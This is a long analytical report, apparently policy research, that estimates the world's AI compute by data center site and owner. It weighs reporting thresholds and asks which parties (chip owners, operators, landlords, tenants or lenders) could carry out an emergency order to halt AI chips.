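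Relying on a single document could produce a much larger error. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found permits for 360 megawatts of gas turbines at Abilene. The eight buildings need almost 1,200 megawatts, most of which has to come from the grid.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, the true value would usually be between 71 and 140. The cooling model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of reference values, such as power calculated from a known number of chips. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data, so errors could be larger at new sites. Product specifications suggest that actual cooling capacity could be from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

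A total for many sites can be more accurate than the estimate for any one of them. If 25 equally large sites had independent errors of this size, the estimate of their combined power would be within about 7 percent of the true figure four times out of five. But some errors shift the estimates for many sites in the same direction. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it usually infers them from what the owner bought in the previous quarter. Sites in the table above range from about 790 to 1,240 H100e per megawatt, so a wrong guess about the chips can matter as much as a wrong guess about the power.

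A mistake about the equipment can cause an error larger than these margins, as happened with Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. Epoch AI mistook its cooling units for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, about ten times the power of a building at Abilene. The researchers realised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. An error that only doubled the estimate would have been harder to notice.

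### Sites that are hard to identify or measure

Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans on the outside, but they can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. 30,000 Trainium2s are equivalent to about 20,000 H100s. Epoch AI knows what these buildings look like, so it can locate them and tell who runs them, but its cooling model doesn't cover them. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack.

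AI chips can also share a building or campus with ordinary cloud servers. SemiAnalysis puts Google's sites around Columbus at more than 1 gigawatt, of which about 500 megawatts are for AI. Counting all of it as AI power would roughly double the estimate. For the same reason, a list of hyperscale data centers can't be used as a list of AI data centers. The hyperscale facilities that Guidi and colleagues found have a combined capacity of about 16 gigawatts, but that figure includes conventional cloud computing.

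The most difficult case is colocation, where a landlord rents space and power to companies that bring their own servers. Leaked records in SourceMaterial's *Amazon’s hidden data centres* (2025) show that Amazon used 924 data centers in 2023. The records list 50 sites in Germany, where a public directory lists four. Amazon used more than 440 colocation facilities in early 2024, which provided about a fifth of its computing power, according to the Daily Herald's *Amazon data center tally tops 900 amid AI frenzy, documents show*. It occupied anything from a few racks to entire buildings.

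These figures cover all of Amazon's computing, and its AI chips may be more concentrated. Older colocation buildings may also be unable to power and cool 100-kilowatt racks. Still, six GB200 racks would qualify as a cluster on Epoch AI's list, and they take up about three square metres of floor, not counting the space around them. An outsider could know the building, its landlord and its total power without knowing that the racks are there.

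### What government records can add

Electricity meters measure a data center's power use directly, while satellite images only allow estimates. Guidi and colleagues had to assume that the data centers they studied used between 48 and 70 percent of their capacity on average, so their estimate of annual consumption runs from 68 to 99 terawatt-hours. Utilities have the actual figures, and they learn about new sites early because developers have to request a connection. In Memphis, the local utility disclosed that the first Colossus site received 150 megawatts and had requested another 150. The Federation of American Scientists could estimate the capacity of the third substation only by comparing its size with another one, and Epoch AI's cooling estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts.

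Meter readings would also help a government check whether a site had stopped operating. Satellite images give weaker signs of activity. Images of Meta's data center in Eagle Mountain showed coloured traces left by moving fans, and cars at the entrances. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats these as strong evidence that two buildings were running, but neither sign would show how many of the chips were in use.

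Tax records can connect hardware with its owner. Epoch AI got information on Goodnight, another Crusoe project in Texas, from a public tax abatement agreement. Where local governments tax business equipment, owners may also have to declare their servers, in filings that outsiders usually can't see. Customs declarations normally list the importer, the goods and their value. A government could compare a company's imports with its known sites and ask where the remaining chips went. But the importer may be a distributor or server maker, so the declaration may not show where the chips end up, and smuggled chips won't appear under their real description.

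Governments don't necessarily collect this information in one place. In March 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA 2026) started pilot surveys of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC area on electricity use, servers and cooling. According to a letter from the EIA, its definition of a data center facility includes "delineated portions" of buildings, so it could cover a hall inside a shared building. But the pilots were voluntary and covered only one data center per company. The agency planned a mandatory survey after the pilots, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

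Utility records have gaps too. A landlord may pay one electricity bill for dozens of tenants, and then the government would need the landlord's contracts to find out whose chips are inside. On-site gas turbines can supply power that never passes through the utility's meter, and permits don't always show how many turbines there are. In Memphis, the company behind Colossus had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs had shown 35 by April 2025.

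## How AI compute is spread across large and small sites

Epoch AI's database of AI data centers listed 99 sites in November 2026, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. With cooling and other overheads, they can draw 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 45 percent of the world's deployed AI compute on 6 November, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. Much of the rest may be in large sites missing from the database, not in small ones.

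### The tracked sites and their share of the total

A year earlier, Epoch AI tracked only 13 sites, all in the United States. They had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered by then, a share Epoch AI put at about 15 percent. The share at tracked sites reached 26 percent at the end of March 2026. Epoch AI calculated this by dividing the 5.2 million H100e running at those sites by the 20.2 million sold through 2025, assuming that chips take three months to start running. By mid-September, it tracked 86 sites, and their share was 44 percent.

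The November figures can be converted into a rough world total. In the data behind *The Build-out* (Globaia, 2026), an interactive chart made from a copy of the September database, the 86 sites had 13.9 million H100e and 13.3 gigawatts of IT power on 1 September, or about 1,050 H100e per megawatt. At the same ratio, the 15.7 gigawatts in November correspond to 16.5 million H100e. If this is 45 percent of the total, the world had about 37 million. That estimate lies between the 31 million H100e sold by the end of June and the roughly 40 million that the growth trend implies for the end of September.

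The five largest sites then have these shares of the world total:

| Site | Thousand H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475 | 4.0% |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019 | 2.8% |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818 | 2.2% |
| Meta Prometheus | 770 | 2.1% |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769 | 2.1% |
| All five | 4,851 | 13% |

The five together hold 9 percent of the world's AI compute if coverage is 30 percent, and 23 percent if it is 78 percent. Uncertainty about chip sales alone can't explain an interval this wide. If the sites hold 16.5 million H100e, coverage of 78 percent would mean a world total of only 21 million, well below even the low estimate of sales by June. The tracked sites would probably have to hold more than Epoch AI estimates for coverage to be that high.

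Estimates for single sites change a lot. An Epoch AI list from earlier in November put Colossus 2 at 1.11 million H100e, and the current figure is a third higher. Epoch AI put Prometheus at 760,000 H100e in June, but the site didn't make the top five on the November list, so its estimate was then below 637,000. The estimate for a data center that Alibaba runs in Zhangbei, China, fell from 130,000 H100e in June to 32,000 in September, when Epoch AI assumed that the site uses Nvidia's slow H20s. Epoch AI expects its compute estimate for a record-sized site to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value four times out of five. For other sites the factor is 1.5, because less information is public and Epoch AI has spent less time on them.

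### How unequal the sites are

Epoch AI's June 2026 table lists 56 sites, 39 of which were running on 11 June. Those 39 had 7.7 million H100e in total. The mean per site was 198,000 and the median was 140,000, because a few very large sites pull up the mean. If chips take three months to install, the 7.7 million should be compared with the total that chipmakers had sold by the end of March, which was about 25 million H100e.

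| Group on 11 June 2026 | Million H100e | Share of tracked compute | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 largest sites | 4.4 | 58% | 18% |
| 25 largest sites | 6.8 | 89% | 27% |
| All 39 running sites | 7.7 | 100% | 31% |

The 14 smallest sites together held 11 percent of the tracked compute. Each had less than 100,000 H100e, an amount that needs about 100 megawatts at the average ratio of power to compute.

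Estimating the share of the world's AI compute held by the 50 largest sites requires the longer November list. In June, the larger half of the running sites held 81 percent of the tracked compute. If compute is spread about as unevenly across the November list, its 50 largest sites hold at least four fifths of the list's compute, or around 36 percent of the world total. The other 49 sites would add about 9 percentage points.

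Small sites may hold more of the world's compute than Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) suggests, because the list normally includes a US site only if it will have about 100 megawatts of IT power when fully built. The minimum is lower for sites elsewhere. Most of the small sites on the list are therefore early stages of large sites, sites outside the US or exceptions. An American company with 20 megawatts of AI chips and no plans to expand would normally be left out, so the list can't show how many such companies there are.

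### Growth of the largest site

The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI tested this by repeatedly adding random errors to its estimates, and most of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. The record has changed hands often:

| Date | Largest site | Thousand H100e |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100 |
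| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475 |

The first five rows are from the June table, so later revisions may have changed some of them.

The largest data center's share of the world's AI compute has risen only slightly in two years. Colossus 1 had about 3 percent of the AI compute running in September 2024, Prometheus had about 3 percent in June 2026, and Colossus 2 has about 4 percent now.

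In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projected that the Goodnight site in Texas would reach 2.0 million H100e in October 2027. If the world total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will be around 85 million H100e by then, and Goodnight would have a little over 2 percent. Two larger sites, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Richland Parish, Louisiana, could bring the largest site's share back to 3 or 4 percent around the start of 2028. These projections are based on construction plans, and Epoch AI considers delays more likely than early openings.

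An older dataset, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months over that period. The top system was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 Nvidia GPUs, in 2019 and Colossus, with 200,000, in March 2025. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* page now marks it as deprecated, so its shares don't reliably describe 2026.

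### What the missing 55 percent may contain

Some of the compute missing from the tracked sites may not be running yet. If chips took six months to start running instead of three, the tracked sites' compute on 1 September should be compared with the 25 million H100e sold by the end of March instead of the 31 million sold by the end of June. The tracked sites would then have had 56 percent of the running compute, and the 6 million H100e sold from April to June would have been in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished halls.

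Data centers that opened before 2024 account for another part of the missing compute, because Epoch AI mostly leaves them out to focus on buildings designed for AI. Chipmakers had sold only about 2 million H100e by the end of 2023, or 5 percent of the current total, but operators can put newer chips into old buildings. In Dalton, Georgia, for example, a landlord announced in 2024 that it would rebuild an existing data center for CoreWeave's AI chips, and the site is now on Epoch AI's list. Similar upgrades at older campuses that Epoch AI doesn't track would add to the missing compute.

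Coverage is also uneven between countries. Only three of the 86 sites covered in September were in China. Globaia attributes this to limits on what researchers can verify from open sources. Epoch AI says it may have missed a large facility outside the United States.

The changes to Epoch AI's list between June and September are the best evidence that it is missing large sites as well as small ones. Counting the openings Epoch AI expected in June, the 56 sites then on the list would have had 9.8 million H100e on 1 September. The September list had 13.9 million for the same date. The extra 4.1 million, about 13 percent of the world total, came mainly from 30 additional sites and from revised estimates for sites already on the list.

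The sizes of the added sites are less certain. Some were small, such as a cluster with 11,000 H100e in a shared building in Atlanta and CoreWeave's site in Dalton with 32,000. Thirty sites of that size would have added less than a million H100e, so unless revisions account for most of the increase, many of the new entries must have been well above 100,000 H100e.

Epoch AI argues that few sites are likely to be larger than those it has identified, because it looks for the largest first. This is a good reason to think it knows most of the record-sized sites, but a weaker one for sites of around 150 megawatts, which are large by most definitions but far from a record. Pilz and colleagues' list, based mostly on public reports, included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, so even important systems can be missing from such lists. Satellite images have since improved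 coverage, and the Federation of American Scientists advises against relying on permits and company publications alone.

### A low and a high estimate for small sites

These possibilities give a low and a high estimate of the compute in sites with less than 100 megawatts of IT power. Both use Epoch AI's central coverage estimate and assume that such sites hold 11 percent of the tracked compute, as they did in June. The low estimate assumes that untracked large sites hold 25 percent of the world total, about twice the share found by September to be missing from the June list, and that another 15 percent isn't running yet. The high estimate assumes that Epoch AI has found nearly all the large sites and that chips start running within three months.

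| Part of the world total | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked sites of 100 MW or more | 40% | 40% |
| Tracked sites under 100 MW | 5% | 5% |
| Untracked sites of 100 MW or more | 25% | 5% |
| Untracked sites under 100 MW | 15% | 50% |
| Chips not yet running | 15% | 0% |
| **All sites under 100 MW** | **20%** | **55%** |

The range would widen to about 15 to 67 percent if the calculation also used the ends of Epoch AI's coverage interval and divided the missing part in the same proportions.

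The number of sites somebody would have to find differs greatly between the two cases. At 37 million H100e in total, small sites would have 7 million in the low case and 20 million in the high one. If the average small site is about the size of CoreWeave's in Dalton, which has some 30,000 H100e on 28 megawatts, there would be about 250 small sites in the low case and almost 700 in the high one. There would also be around 45 untracked large sites with 200,000 H100e each in the low case, but only nine in the high one.

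Epoch AI warns that the many data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Still, the high case for their share looks too high. It allows for only nine untracked large sites worldwide, including those in China and campuses from before 2024, although Epoch AI added 43 sites of various sizes between June and November. Forty-five untracked large sites are harder to rule out, but many of them would have to be in places where Epoch AI has looked less. Around a third seems a reasonable guess for the small sites' share, and the next revision of the list could change it by 10 percentage points.

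### What reporting thresholds would catch

A government can learn about compute that outsiders can't see by requiring everyone above a certain size to report it. Past and proposed thresholds differ by a factor of several thousand. The next table converts them using ratios from about 680 H100e per megawatt, typical of H100s, to about 1,200, typical of recent Blackwell chips. The last column estimates how much of the world's AI compute each threshold would cover if every country applied it.

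| Threshold | H100e | IT power | Share of world compute caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order 14110: 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,500 | 42–74 MW | 50–75% |
| EU rule: 500 kW of IT power | 340–600 | 0.5 MW | about 95% |
| MIRI draft agreement: 16 H100s | 16 | 13–23 kW | about 99% |

President Biden signed executive order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, if the machines were in one data center and had fast network connections. At the H100's 8-bit speed, the threshold corresponds to

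$$\frac{10^{20}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}} \approx 50{,}500 \text{ H100e}.$$

The order didn't specify a number format, so a company could have argued for counting 16-bit operations, which would have doubled the threshold to 101,000 H100s.

Two sites on Epoch AI's list are very close to the 8-bit threshold. CoreWeave's data center in Norway, with 42 megawatts and 50,800 H100e, is just above it and would have to report, while one in Melbourne, with 41 megawatts and 46,500 H100e, would not. Because the threshold is set in operations per second, it can miss very large sites with slow chips. Alibaba's Zhangbei site has four times the power of either but would not have to report, because its estimated 213,000 H20s add up to only 32,000 H100e.

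In June, 34 of the 39 running sites on the list exceeded the threshold, and they held 97 percent of the tracked compute. The worldwide share is lower because small sites are untracked. If 10 to 50 percent of the compute at sites under 100 megawatts is at sites above the threshold, the order would cover 50 to 75 percent of the worldwide total, at perhaps 90 to 140 sites of average size. The rule would be much less selective today than in 2023. When Colossus 1 opened in 2024, its 100,000 H100s were only about twice the threshold, and Colossus 2 is now 29 times the threshold.

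The EU threshold comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, which covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, whether or not they run AI. Four of Nvidia's GB200 racks, at about 150 kilowatts each, exceed that threshold. Because the rule counts all IT equipment, it also covers a single AI rack inside a larger conventional facility. But operators report mainly on energy, water and waste heat, not on how many AI chips they have, and the directive exempts data centers that serve only defence or civil protection. A register for an emergency cut would also have to ask operators about their chips and include military sites.

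If every country applied the EU threshold, the sites below it would mostly be server rooms at companies, universities and laboratories. Ten thousand such rooms with 200 H100e each would hold 2 million H100e, or about 5 percent of the world total. The number of rooms is a guess, but there would have to be several times as many to change that share much.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft international agreement in 2025 with a far lower threshold. The draft, which has no legal force, would require any set of connected AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Seven GB200 GPUs, a tenth of a rack, would exceed the threshold, but it would take 107 H20s.

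It would take at least 23,000 separate sets of chips below this threshold to make up 1 percent of the world total. Owners would have to declare almost all other chips, including those in the 10,000 hypothetical server rooms that the EU threshold misses. Inspectors would find few of those rooms from satellite images. They would depend on sales records, owners coming forward, or electricity data, though 16 H100s draw no more power than a few electric ovens.

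## Owners, operators, landlords and users

A government with a complete register of chips still has to decide who should receive the order to stop them. Up to five parties can claim to hold the compute at one site. One company owns the chips, a second may own the building, and a third may run its power and cooling. A customer, often an AI developer, rents the computing time, and a lender may have a claim on the building or the hardware.

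### What each party can stop

| Party | What it can do when told to stop | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Stop scheduling jobs, lock out customers, shut down servers | Customers may have contracts for the capacity |
| Facility operator | Cut power to a hall or a building | Also stops unrelated work in the same hall |
| Building owner | End or not renew the lease | Slow, and the tenant can take its chips elsewhere |
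| Cloud tenant | Stop its own workloads, give up the rental | The chip owner can find another customer |
| Lender | Call in the loan or seize the collateral after a default | Slow, and a new owner may restart the chips |

A cloud company that owns chips usually also manages the servers, so it can shut them down remotely without knowing what its customers run on them. An operator can cut the power without access to the servers. Lenders have the weakest position, and they may have reason to oppose a pause, because idle chips generate no revenue to repay a loan. If a lender seized and sold the chips, the government might have to send the buyer a new order.

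Legal ownership can be more complicated than the table shows. Epoch AI assigns chips to whichever company controls them, without strict legal criteria, although a joint venture or outside investors may own part of the hardware. Its data helps in deciding whom to contact, but a lawyer would still have to check whom the order should name.

### Four large sites

The parties combine differently at three of the largest running data centers and one still under construction.

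| Site | Chip owner | Building owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | Crusoe and investors | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX, possibly with investors | SpaceX, possibly with investors | SpaceX, Anthropic, Google, Cursor |
| Hyperion (planned) | Meta | Blue Owl funds (80%), Meta (20%) | Meta |

Abilene has the longest chain of owners, operators and users. Crusoe designed, built and operates the first two buildings, and funds of the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure sponsor the project (Crusoe, 2024). Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025) describes a $3.4 billion joint venture for these buildings and a $2.3 billion construction loan that JPMorgan Chase arranged. Bisnow reported that the partners later raised another $11.6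 billion in debt and equity for the second phase. According to the technology writer Siegler, Oracle has a 15-year lease, pays for the Nvidia chips and rents them to OpenAI.

If ordered to stop work at Abilene, OpenAI could comply, but Oracle's servers would remain available to other customers. Oracle could shut down all the servers. Crusoe could do the same by cutting the power, though it would have to cut both the grid connection and the on-site gas plant. Blue Owl and JPMorgan have money in the buildings, but that gives them no obvious way to turn off Oracle's chips.

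When one tenant withdraws from a site, another may move in. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene. By October, Microsoft was the likely tenant for additional capacity on the campus, according to TechRadar's *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas*.

New Carlisle is much simpler because Amazon built the campus for Anthropic and owns the chips. One order to Amazon would cover the building, the servers and the cloud service. DataCenterNews reports that the local utility, Indiana Michigan Power, supplies the high-voltage connection. The utility could therefore cut off grid power, but not the backup generators.

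An order to Anthropic would currently stop the same work at New Carlisle, but its scope elsewhere would be unclear. Albergotti (2025), citing an unnamed source, reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that New Carlisle belongs to Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centers in Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* describes a Mississippi campus with 214,000 H100e, and lists Amazon as the chip owner but Anthropic only as a speculative user. Outsiders can therefore be fairly sure that an order to Amazon would cover this campus, but much less sure that an order to Anthropic would.

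SpaceX owns Colossus 2, develops AI there and rents computing capacity to rivals. It acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and the combined AI unit, SpaceXAI, trains its Grok models at the site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, as further users in August 2026. Google has rented about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, with full payments of $920 million a month starting in October. Robonomics' *SpaceX* places these GPUs at Colossus 2 and estimates that Anthropic rents another 95,000 there. If the chips are typical Blackwells, the two rentals together would account for about 35 percent of the site's current compute.

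An order that told SpaceXAI only to stop developing its own models could therefore leave about a third of Colossus 2 running. An order to SpaceX, which owns the chips, would cover the whole site. SpaceX would have a strong financial reason to object, since Google and Anthropic have agreed to pay it a combined $2.17 billion a month, or $26 billion a year, for capacity at its data centers.

Cancelling the contracts would be a slow way to stop any computing. According to SpaceX's stock market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026), Anthropic's agreements run through May 2029, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice. Musk later posted that the lease lasts 180 days, after which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice (The Next Web, *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*). If the 180 days began in early May, they ended in early November, and Anthropic could lose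 the capacity within three months. Google's agreement has no such right to cancel until after 31 December 2026.

Musk has also claimed that SpaceX can "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, though Fortune (2026) notes that the press release contained no such clause. Even if SpaceX has this right, using it would only take the chips away from Anthropic. SpaceX could then use them for its own models, so the world's total compute would not change. A government that wanted to cut the power instead would also have to stop the gas turbines that xAI installed across the state border in Mississippi.

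At Hyperion, the Meta site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, ownership of the buildings is separate from ownership of the chips. Data Center Frontier's *Meta's $27B Hyperion Campus* reports that Blue Owl funds own 80 percent of a joint venture that will pay about $27 billion for the buildings, power, cooling and network connections. Meta owns the other 20 percent and will lease the whole campus for an initial four years, with options to extend, according to Capacity. In *Meta Hyperion*, Epoch AI expects Meta to own and use the chips, which should provide 4.1 million H100e in early 2028.

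Building ownership is the wrong measure for estimating how much compute an order can stop. A list of data centers by building owner would show Blue Owl with a large stake in both Abilene and Hyperion, which could together hold more than 5 million H100e in early 2028, but Blue Owl would control few or none of the chips.

### How much compute the largest developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates the compute that five large US developers used for research, training and inference (running finished models) at the end of 2025. The estimate includes rented chips but excludes chips that a parent company uses for something else.

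| Developer | Thousand H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | Its disclosed power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | Assumed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | Assumed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | The Colossus data centers |

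The figure for OpenAI is fairly well supported. Epoch AI interprets the company's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts as IT power, allowing a 10 percent chance that it is total facility power, and converts it into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives almost the same result, 1.64 million H100e.

Epoch AI bases its estimate of Anthropic's compute on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch assumes that roughly half of this power goes to Trainium2 chips, and gets an average of 865 H100e per megawatt. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three quarters as much power as OpenAI, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, but OpenAI may also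 have been wrong about its competitor.

Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are harder to estimate because they share chips with the rest of their companies. For DeepMind, Epoch AI's central estimates combine as follows:

$$4.98\text{ million} \times 0.69 \times (0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57) \approx 1.58\text{ million H100e}$$

The first number is the compute Google owned, and the second is the share already running. Google's finance chief said about half of the company's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, so the bracket has two halves. DeepMind's shares of those halves, 35 and 57 percent, are largely guesswork, because the cloud half includes paid use of DeepMind's Gemini models as well as chips rented to other companies. For Meta, Epoch AI similarly assumes the lab gets about half of the running chips, and adds a small amount of rented capacity.

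The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025 if chips start running one quarter after they are sold. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 3.5 million, or 22 percent. With a lag of two quarters, these three companies' share would be 30 percent. Epoch AI estimated a similar range of 20 to 30 percent in May 2026 and concluded that all five companies probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

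These shares are probably rising. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their compute during 2026 while the world's total tripled, their joint share would rise from 18 percent to 24 percent. Epoch AI calculates that at those rates a 20 percent share would double in two and a half years.

### What the rest of the compute does

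A large part of the remaining compute runs recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements each person sees. Meta's recommenders now use large transformers, the type of model also used in chatbots, and Meta credits them with much of the recent increase in time spent on Facebook and Instagram. Industry commentators estimated in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs.

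Epoch AI's central estimates imply that recommenders and other internal uses outside the two companies' AI labs took about 0.8 million H100e at Meta and 0.7 million at Google at the end of 2025. Together, these uses took about 10 percent of the world's running compute. If an emergency order cut running compute by 90 percent, exempting them would therefore use up everything the order allowed to keep running. The exemption would also leave both companies with chips that could train language models, and Meta had already shifted its priorities towards such models in late 2025.

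Subtracting these internal uses and the five developers' compute leaves about 8 million H100e, or half of the running total. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown. It thinks smaller language model developers use some of this compute, as do companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other likely uses are image and audio generation, biology and robotics. The remainder also includes compute used by Chinese companies and by the AI divisions of Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch AI knows little about the compute of those two divisions.

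### Orders to developers and orders to chip owners

If the five developers had stopped all their workloads at the end of 2025, the world's running compute would have fallen by at most 38 percent, far short of 90 percent. The fall would have been smaller if the chips' owners had put them to other uses. Chips can change users quickly. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic all of Colossus 1's capacity, more than 220,000 GPUs, within the month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), while xAI continued its own work at Colossus 2.

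Developers also can't necessarily stop every copy of their models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on capacity that OpenAI may not control. That capacity may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. An order to stop those copies would have to go to Microsoft, or require OpenAI to withdraw the models from Microsoft.

Orders addressed to chip owners would cover much more compute than the same number addressed to users. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, three times what DeepMind used, and Meta owned 2.3 million, more than twice what its lab used. An order could also require cloud companies to keep chips idle after a customer leaves, which an order to the customer can't ensure.

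The difference is smallest at sites such as Abilene and New Carlisle, where one developer uses all the chips. A government that tested its plan only there could easily conclude that orders to developers were enough. Most of the difference would come from recommender systems, smaller cloud customers and companies that run AI on their own servers.

Orders to developers would still be useful for a partial pause, because a developer knows which of its jobs train new models and which serve existing users. But adding up the compute covered by the two kinds of order would count some of it twice. For example, New Carlisle's 818,000 H100e would appear under both Amazon and Anthropic.

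Developers may also come to own more of the compute they use. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are interested in investing in their own compute, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. An order to Anthropic as chip owner would cover those TPUs even if they were in someone else's building.

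## The five largest owners

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Orders to these five companies could therefore cover most of the world's AI chips, though not the 90 percent that Buterin wants to be able to switch off. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because it didn't yet have final data.

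| Owner | Million H100e, end of 2025 | Share of world total | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | Its own TPUs, Nvidia |
| Microsoft | about 3.5 | 17% | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 12% | Nvidia, its own Trainium |
| Meta | 2.3 | 12% | Nvidia, AMD |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% | Nvidia |
| All five | about 14 | 71% | |

Epoch AI gives 90 percent intervals of 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e for Google and 1.87 to 2.84 million for Meta. If the estimate for Microsoft is about as uncertain as the one for Meta, Microsoft owned between 2.8 and 4.3 million. Google is fairly clearly the largest owner, but Amazon and Meta are too close to rank.

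The five companies' 14.2 million H100e are 71 percent of the world total of 20 million. Epoch AI at one point gave their share as about two thirds, up from roughly 60 percent. The two-thirds figure probably comes from a mistake that Epoch AI (2026) corrected on 15 April. It had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of "other" owners, which inflated the world total by about a million H100e. With a total of 21 million, the five companies' share would be 68 percent.

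### Google's lead

Google leads because of its TPUs, which make up around three quarters of its compute. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* gives central estimates of 3.73 million H100e in TPUs and 1.23 million in Nvidia chips. With only its Nvidia chips, Google would have ranked fourth, slightly ahead of Oracle. The other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia, though Amazon gets a little over a third of its compute from its own Trainium2 chips.

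In 2025, Google paid Broadcom some $12–13 billion for TPUs that added about 2.8 million H100e to its stock. Its Nvidia stock grew by only 0.8 million H100e. Epoch AI assumes that Google accounted for about 9 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue that year, or around $18 billion including networking equipment. If we ranked the owners by the price of their chips instead of their speed, Microsoft would probably come first.

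Google's total stock of AI compute grew 3.7-fold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled, so Google's share rose from about 20 to 25 percent. That increase could explain much of the group's gain since early 2024.

The estimates for Meta and Microsoft are somewhat too low because they leave out the companies' in-house chips. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own, but according to Epoch AI, both companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon.

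### How Epoch AI divides up Nvidia's sales

Epoch AI assigns every TPU sold through 2025 to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder, because Nvidia has many customers and doesn't publish a list of who bought what. It does comment on its largest customers when it reports its earnings, and Epoch AI starts from these remarks:

| Quarter ending | Share of data center revenue | Nvidia's term | Companies that Epoch AI thinks it covers |
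|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | roughly 45% | Cloud service providers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2025 | about 50% | Large cloud service providers | The same four |
| April 2025 | just under 50% | Large cloud service providers | The same four |
| July 2025 | about 50% | Large cloud service providers | The same four |
| January 2026 | slightly over 50% | Hyperscalers | The same four and Meta |

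The percentages hardly change, even though they cover different groups of companies. Meta doesn't rent out computing power, so Epoch AI assumes that "large cloud service providers" excludes it. Adding Meta's purchases brings the five companies to about 60 percent for most of 2025. For the last quarter in the table, Nvidia's finance chief said that the figure covered the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers, so Epoch AI uses 53 percent without adding Meta separately.

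Epoch AI also assumes that Nvidia's figures include chips that reach the five companies through server makers such as Dell or Foxconn. This is very likely right, because so much of Nvidia's hardware passes through these firms that the five companies' direct purchases alone could hardly make up half of its revenue.

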